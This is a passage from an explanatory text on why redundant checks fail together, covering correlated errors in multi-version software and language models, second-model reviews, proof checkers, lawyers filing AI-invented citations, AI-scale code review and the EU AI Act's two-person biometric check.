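This matters most when regulators require extreme reliability. Engineers usually read the US rules for critical aircraft systems as allowing no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate by watching one system. If two programs failed independently, engineers could instead test each one until they were confident that it failed no more than once in about 32,000 hours, then multiply the two rates. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments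 cannot justify assuming independence at this level either.

### How difficult inputs make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why programs written by separate people need not fail independently. Of all the people who might have written the program, some share t(x) would write one that fails on input x. This share measures how difficult the input is.

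If we choose a program at random, and an input at random in the proportions in which inputs occur in use, the chance that the program fails on that input is the average difficulty, E[t].

Now choose two programs without letting the choice of one affect the choice of the other. On a given input x, each fails with probability t(x), so both fail with probability t(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

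P(both fail) = E[t²].

The variance of t, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is Var(t) = E[t²] − (E[t])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = (E[t])² + Var(t).

The first term is what independence predicts. Variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than independent programs would, even if their writers have never met. The first program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the second is more likely to fail on it too.

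Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with t = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with t = 0.5. A single program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.059², or 0.35%, of inputs. In fact, both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, which is about seven times as many. The earlier invented example of easy and hard drug errors, used to explain why pairs of nurses caught fewer errors than expected, works the same way.

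A third program adds little in this example. When two programs have both failed, the input is almost certainly a hard one, so the third has about a 50% chance of failing too. On inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding programs to a majority vote makes failure more likely. If each program has a 60% chance of failing (t = 0.6), a majority of three fails about 65% of the time.

This model is hard to turn into a prediction for a real system. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual, because engineers seldom have the data to estimate how much difficulty varies. They would need to know how often programs written by many different programmers fail on each kind of input, but most projects pay for only one program.

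### Different methods with different weak points

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They considered what happens if the programmers deliberately use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. If t_A(x) and t_B(x) are the difficulties of an input under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

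The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If inputs that are hard for method A are easier than average for method B, the two programs will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The table continues the worked example. Each program still fails on 5.9% of inputs, but in the last row the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa.

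| Pair of programs | Both fail | Second also fails when first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs hard for both | 2.5% | 43% |
| Independent failures | 0.35% | 5.9% |
| Different inputs hard for each | 0.11% | 1.8% |

Using a different method does not guarantee the last row. Two programs in different computer languages would still fail together if both programmers forgot that three points can form an angle of 180°. A project therefore has to identify which inputs are difficult for each method, and choose a second method that works well on the first one's hard cases. Knight and Leveson make a similar point about hardware designers, who look for ways duplicate parts could fail together and change the design to avoid them, instead of relying on chance to make the parts different.

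### AI models that choose the same wrong answer

N-version programming was expensive because a project had to pay for every version. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions again. The success of these experiments will depend partly on whether different models make different mistakes.

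*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

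No model saw another's answer, so anchoring cannot explain the agreement. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and models trained on much of the same text may choose the same ones.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a conditional miss rate. Suppose the reviewer also gets half of the lead's wrong questions wrong, and chooses the lead's answer in 60% of those. It would then confirm 30% of the lead's errors. For another 20% of the lead's errors, the reviewer would choose a different wrong answer, and the disagreement would at least show that something needed checking.

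Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. On HELM, accuracy made more difference than company. The study's statistical model implies that two models of average accuracy would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate would do so about 74% of the time. A reviewer model from another company may therefore be less independent than developers hope, especially if both models are accurate.

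Part of this pattern could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, two strong models that both answer correctly will count as making the same mistake. The earlier physics experiment showed that answer-key mistakes can be common in some question sets, but they are unlikely to explain why almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

A different brand name does not guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

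The researchers then used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge accepted many wrong answers because it had made the same mistakes, so it gave models less accurate than itself higher scores than they deserved. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company.

### A forecasting study and a misleading correlation

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even stronger overlap in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a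 single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports, because both errors in each pair are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every question would each have an error of −0.5 when the outcome is yes and +0.5 when it is no. Their errors would correlate perfectly, even though neither forecaster is biased. Two good forecasters will also err in the same direction when something surprising happens. To test for shared mistakes, researchers would have to compare the forecasts separately for questions that ended in yes and those that ended in no.

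Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation between the models with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, which may have used different tasks and measured correlation differently. The models also answered after the events had happened, and had probably seen some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions for this reason, but removing them barely changed the correlation.

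The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared weakness. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A second model with the same tendency would often agree with the first model's overestimate.

### Does a different model find different errors?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The reviewers received only the finished work, not the conversation that produced it.

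A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), 29 more than the Claude review alone. Adding a second Claude review instead brought the total to 64 (42.7%), a gain of only eight.

The two models' misses still overlapped. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have raised the total to only 87.

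GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was the better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces that allowed a fair comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, while one review each by GPT-5.4 and Claude found 82. That difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, did no better than a second review by Claude.

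The work is also a single-author preprint with gaps in its records. The raw output of the Claude reviews no longer exists. Song excluded one run of another set of Claude reviews because most of its supposed findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. The 85 and 64 errors came from one of the better combinations of runs. Across all the runs, pairs with one review by each model found 45–57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%.

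The scoring may have favoured GPT-5.4. The program that scored whether a reviewer had found an error relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. The program could also credit a reviewer who had named the right line without describing the right fault. Nobody checked its decisions by hand.

### Running the work against tests and specifications

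Some checks can catch a mistake without another reader having to notice it. If a program should return items 6 to 10 of a list, a test can run it and compare the output with those five items. The result doesn't depend on how familiar the code looks or how confident its author sounds.

Zietsman (2026) compared AI reviewers with specifications that a computer could run, which stated what a program should do in particular situations. In three small experiments, he planted 15 bugs in short functions. The specifications caught all 15, which was almost certain because he had written them to target bugs he already knew about. The bugs that the AI reviewers missed are more informative.

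In the first experiment, Claude found every textbook bug in every run, including one in the rule for leap years. It did worse when the code broke a professional convention that the code did not reveal. One function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap in all five runs and stated each time that the wrong values were the official ones. OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q missed it too, but Google's Gemini caught it every time. All four models missed a bug that allowed an external cause of injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid.

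These results illustrate both sides of the Littlewood–Miller model. Gemini helped with the fuel rule because it had information the other models lacked. With the medical rule, even four models lacked the same information, and a specification supplied it. In an early version of the second experiment, the code comments accidentally stated the correct conventions. That version tested whether reviewers can compare code with a specification, so Zietsman removed the comments and ran the experiment again.

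A test is only as independent as its expected answer. If the model that wrote a program also writes its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Zietsman cites research finding that AI-written tests tended to repeat the error patterns of the models that wrote them. Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. They suggest that people who construct test data also make the same errors as the programmers.

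A faulty program can also pass a fixed number of tests. A program that fails on 0.07% of random inputs, the average in Knight and Leveson's experiment, has about an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests. Developers sometimes avoid calculating expected answers by running two programs on a huge number of inputs and looking for disagreements. This makes large-scale testing easier, but it misses errors that both programs make in the same way.

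### What a proof checker confirms

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, but a mathematical proof can show that a program gives the right result for every possible input. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules. It rejects a proof if a step is missing, whereas the AI graders in the earlier experiment often gave full marks to incomplete solutions. The checker may contain bugs, but it does not share the training of the model that wrote the proof.

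A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list and writes the requirement "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. They should also have required the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

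The straight-line fault could survive in the same way. If the formal statement defined three points as lying on a line only when the angle was 0°, a program with the same omission would meet that definition. The checker would approve the proof even though the program was wrong about points that form an angle of 180°. A reviewer also has to check the proof's assumptions, because a valid proof from a false assumption is not reliable evidence about the real system.

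The formal statement is usually much less work to read than the proof, so a human reviewer's time is better spent on the statement. A second person can also write their own statement from the original description of what the program should do. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues did this with specifications. The team formally compared two independent specifications before programming began, which allowed them to find and repair mistakes that separate programs written from one specification would all have inherited. Kelly and Avizienis instead had one person write three specifications in different languages, one of them English, which mainly guards against mistakes in notation. Even with two authors, the comparison reveals only where their specifications differ, so it won't catch a requirement that both misunderstood in the same way.

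## Human signatures on AI work in court filings and identity checks

Courts hold lawyers responsible for their filings, whoever or whatever drafted them, partly because a court can fine a lawyer and not a proof checker that approves a bad argument. But a lawyer's signature doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has checked an AI tool's work. In two American cases from 2025, several lawyers handled documents containing invented citations, and most relied on a colleague to have checked them.

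### A brief written by two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the federal court for the Central District of California, Jackie Lacey accused her insurer of acting in bad faith over a claim. Her lawyers sought internal documents that the insurer said were legally privileged. In January 2025 the court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an official who handles part of a case on the court's behalf. The court record (C.D. Cal. (2025)) contains his sanctions order and sworn statements in which three of Lacey's lawyers explain what each had assumed.

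Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey together. On 7 April Wilner asked for a further brief on the documents, due a week later. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, had a trial starting on the day of the deadline. To save time he researched the law with CoCounsel, Google Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool, and emailed an outline to two lawyers at K&L Gates. He did not tell them he had used AI, and they did not ask.

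Keian Vahedy, the K&L Gates associate who wrote the draft, verified the cases he found himself on Westlaw, a legal database, but did not look up the ones in Copeland's outline. He had once worked at Ellis George, knew its standards and believed that the outline was "already cite checked". Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, made general comments on the draft. He trusted Copeland's citations after years of working with him, and presumed that Ellis George would check everything before filing. Copeland, whose firm filed the brief, assumed that someone had thoroughly checked the citations, but nobody had done so when he signed it on 14 April.

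Vahedy thought Copeland had checked the citations before sending them, and Copeland thought somebody had checked them afterwards. As a result, Vahedy verified the citations from a reliable database and skipped the ones from AI.

About nine of the 27 legal citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations did not appear in the decisions the brief attributed them to.

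### What happened when the judge asked

Wilner wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked up the cases. The brief quoted a passage from *National Steel Products*, a real decision, but he could not find the passage. A second case, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not seem to exist. Shortly after 4 p.m. on the day of filing, he emailed the lawyers about both cases.

Copeland supplied replacements, Vahedy confirmed the new wording, and at about 6 p.m. Copeland filed a corrected brief. It still contained about half a dozen of the AI's errors. In the covering email, Vahedy said only that the two references had been "inadvertently included". Keech later explained that by then he had realised any citation check must have gone wrong, but had felt confident that the problem was limited to Wilner's two examples.

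Wilner had looked up only some of the cases, so the two errors he found should have cast doubt on the rest of the brief. The lawyers corrected those two as if they were the only ones, and did not ask how an invented case had got into the brief.

The next day Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, to say whether they had used AI, and to have Copeland or Keech personally review every citation. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy all reported checking the brief, and within three days they had found another nonexistent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, so a real check was well within their ability.

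Their three lists of corrections don't amount to three independent checks, however. Copeland said that he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. All three lists give page 477 for a passage that Wilner had found on page 483, and all three cite a New York appeal decision using the abbreviation for a series of law reports that doesn't cover New York. These shared errors suggest that part of the lists had a common source, though the lawyers may each have looked up every citation, as they swore, and then agreed on the wording.

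Wilner found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He criticised them for not disclosing their use of AI and not checking the first brief, but thought the second filing was perhaps the worst of the three. He struck out the briefs, refused the document requests they supported, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and penalised no individual lawyer. Lacey lost the dispute over the documents, although Wilner said she was clearly not at fault.

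The lawyers argued that the legal principles in the brief were sound even where the citations were not. Wilner rejected this as a defence, but it may help explain why nobody noticed the errors. An experienced lawyer reading a brief for its argument asks whether each statement of law sounds right, and these mostly did. The reader has to open the cited decision to discover that a quotation is invented.

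### A supervisor's citations in Alabama

In California, the lawyers who received the outline trusted a senior colleague at another firm. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the federal court for the Northern District of Alabama, the false citations came from a supervisor who was reviewing a junior colleague's work. Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prisons, against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 the firm filed two motions containing five false citations. Johnson's lawyers spotted them and told the court.

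William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Cranford corrected grammar and typing errors in the additions, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not typically check citations his supervisors added.

Five lawyers' names appeared on one or both motions.

| Lawyer | Part in the work | Outcome |
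|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Added the false citations | Sanctioned |
| William Cranford, of counsel | Drafted, signed and filed both motions without looking up the additions | Sanctioned |
| William Lunsford, partner and head of the practice group | Did not read the first motion; skimmed the second | Sanctioned |
| Daniel Chism, associate | Received drafts of the motions by email but did not review them | Released |
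| Lynette Potter, attorney | Did not know about the motion that carried her name, which Cranford had added by mistake | Released |

Each motion carried four names, but nobody had checked the new citations, so the number of names was a misleading sign of scrutiny.

Lunsford replied to the draft of the second motion within about 15 minutes. He explained that he had not examined it in detail because Reeves had already reviewed it, but Reeves had introduced the errors during that review. Anything a reviewer adds is new work that nobody has reviewed, so an approval covers only the version the reviewer saw.

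Lunsford also said that in over ten years he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. The judge, Anna Manasco, replied that he had described no procedure by which he would have known if Reeves had. Butler Snow later paid another law firm to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving these lawyers, and that firm found no other invented ones. Lunsford's trust may well have been justified nearly all the time, much like that of hospital staff who defer to a colleague with a deserved reputation for accuracy.

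Manasco wrote that the reprimands and modest fines in earlier cases were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she also ordered them to disclose her decision. She released the firm itself, which had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023 and required them to verify anything AI produced. According to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), she cited those repeated warnings as a reason to go beyond a fine and a reprimand.

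Wilner, by contrast, had penalised the firms and spared the individuals. Penalising individuals gives each signer a reason to check the work, while penalising the firm gives it a reason to organise the checking so that nobody can assume a colleague has done it. Neither case shows which approach works better.

### What a signature certifies

The main American rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis in law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The standard is objective, so an honest lawyer who made no reasonable inquiry can still break the rule. The N.D. Ala. order quotes the Supreme Court's description of the signer's responsibility as "personal, nondelegable". Cranford therefore could not defend himself by saying that his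 supervisor had supplied the citations.

Rule 11 did not apply to Cranford's motions because it exempts motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Manasco found that no other rule clearly covered the false citations either, and suspected the drafters had left this gap by accident. She relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She wrote that Cranford's conduct would have been a "textbook" breach of Rule 11 in any other kind of motion. Wilner cited both Rule 11 and the court's inherent power, although the brief before him also concerned discovery.

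A signature makes someone responsible for a reasonable inquiry, but it is poor evidence that the inquiry took place. Cranford was fully responsible for the added citations, but he would apparently have signed whether they were real or invented. His approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and provided no assurance about them. An assistant who looks up every case can provide a great deal of assurance without signing anything.

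Responsibility can still lead to more checking if lawyers expect consequences for skipping it. After the Alabama case, Butler Snow promised a procedure for confirming that every citation in a filing exists, is accurate and is relevant. It also said it needed to tell junior lawyers clearly that they must verify anything they sign, even when it comes from a senior colleague. These changes address the failure directly, but when the firm announced them, nobody could know whether its lawyers would follow them.

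Better evidence would be a record of who opened each cited decision, in which database, and whether they did so after the last edit. A dishonest or hurried lawyer could still fill it in falsely, but it would at least describe a check. Opening the decision in an established database also avoids relying on the AI tool a second time. The lawyer doesn't need to form a separate opinion of the case before looking at the brief, because the published decision shows whether the quotation is there.

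Checking even a small sample of the citations would have helped in California. Nine of the 27 were faulty, so a lawyer who looked up five at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one faulty citation. Some of the nine had only minor faults, such as a wrong page number, and the chance of picking at least one of the two nonexistent cases would have been about 34%. Sampling is a quick way to find out whether a document needs a full check, but it can't replace one.

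### Do two people catch what the machine gets wrong?

The lawyers in the court cases worked at different times and in different offices. Psychologists have also tested people monitoring the same automated system side by side. In a 2000 paper, *Automation Bias and Errors*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated flight task. An automated aid in the task sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave advice that the other instruments contradicted.

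The crews did no better than the individuals. They were as likely to miss a problem when the aid gave no alert, and as likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. Training participants about these errors made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss problems. A second person who relies on the same alarm as the first can miss the same problems. The participants were students and the aid was far simpler than today's AI models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a modern crew or legal team would fail. But its results support those of the later chemical-plant experiments in which pairs checked automation less than individuals did.

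One possible remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who wrote down a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

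Recording an answer first therefore made the radiologists more independent of the AI, but also more likely to reject good advice. Whether it improves the final decision depends on how often the radiologist and the AI are each right when they disagree, and on how the disagreement is resolved. If the radiologist has the last word, some of the AI's correct findings will be lost, as happened with the breast-screening panels. Sending disagreements to a third person would not rely on the radiologist to seek help.

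Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with choices about food. One method, similar to the arrangement above, was to ask people for an initial answer. Taken together, the methods reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with only showing an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the methods that helped most, so reviewers who are allowed to choose how they work with an AI may choose a less protective way.

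### When AI writes code faster than people can review it

A lawyer can look up 27 citations in an afternoon, but reviewing program code takes longer, and AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code to review. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before it is merged into the main program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between those who regard human review as a bottleneck and those who want people to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that people must not review the code. Some of its critics answer that humans "own the merge button", but a person can press the button without reading the code, just as a lawyer can sign a filing without reading the cases it cites.

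*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes each engineer completed. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written with AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

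| Share of all changes | Before the rise | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

By the end, the company was handling about 310 changes for every 100 it handled in early 2025. If the shares in the table apply to those two periods, the number of changes that a person reviewed more than doubled, from about 89 to 211, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

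Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes they reviewed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. An approval without comment, like a signature on a brief, doesn't show what the reviewer examined. The reviewer may have read the code and found nothing that needed a comment.

When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. The researchers interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with these changes. The overall decline in review therefore seems to come more from the volume of work and the company's decision to rely on automated review than from reviewers trusting AI-written code.

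Over the same period, the share of changes that developers merged into the main program stayed about the same, and the share made to revert earlier changes fell slightly. A manager might conclude that the lost human reviews had added little.

The merge rate is weak evidence for that conclusion because it partly measures how willing reviewers are to approve. It can stay flat if reviewers become more lenient as the work gets worse, or if both the work and the reviewing remain good.

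The revert rate is more informative, because a revert usually means someone found a reason to undo a change after it passed review. If the new arrangements had let through many obvious and damaging faults, reverts should have risen. He and colleagues reasonably treat their results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The figures will not include security weaknesses that nobody has exploited or code that works today but will be hard to modify next year.

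The number of problems can also grow while their share stays flat. After allowing for AI use, the researchers estimated that each developer was making 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their previous level. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the researchers call this comparison coarse because they did not know which files each fix changed.

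The revert rate also can't show how much assurance the human reviewers had provided. It would stay flat if the AI reviewers caught the same faults that people used to catch, if the human reviewers had never caught many, or if the AI-written code contained fewer faults to begin with. To separate these explanations, the company could plant known faults in a sample of changes and count how many each kind of reviewer finds. It could also send a random sample of AI-approved changes to people who don't know the AI's verdict.

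He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read. A company could then give its limited human attention to the changes where a fault would do the most harm. The company they studied officially measured success by the number of merged changes, whether or not a person had read them.

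### Two people for one biometric match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires two human checks for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people by comparing features such as their faces with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. An operator might use one to search for a face from security-camera footage. The requirement doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo.

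Before an organisation takes any action or decision based on a match from such a system, at least two people must have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed this requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The requirement for two people does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. National laws could therefore remove the second check in fields where a wrong match can do especially serious harm, as it did to Mayfield.

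The Act does not define "separately". The most natural reading is that each person must do their own verification, so a supervisor could not just countersign a colleague's report. But the Act does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's verdict.

Recital 73, part of the Act's official explanatory introduction, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It adds that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. But a log could show two names and two times even if the second person had seen the first one's approval before looking at the images. The recital guides interpretation but does not settle whether such a check counts as separate. A regulator or court might decide that it does not, since the second person would add little protection by copying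 the first.

Knowing the first person's verdict can make the second person miss more errors. At the "high dependence" level used in nuclear safety analysis, someone who normally misses 20% of errors would miss 60% of those the first person missed. The log would still show two confirmations for each error they both missed.

Hiding the first verdict might not remove all of this dependence. Both reviewers would still know that the system had reported a match. As with the FBI's computer search, the wrong matches will also tend to be people who look alike.

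An organisation that wanted to do more than the legal minimum could hide the first person's verdict from the second, and the system's similarity score from both. It could also add decoys, as in blind verification of fingerprints, using pairs of similar faces that it knows belong to different people. This would show how often its reviewers confirm a wrong match.
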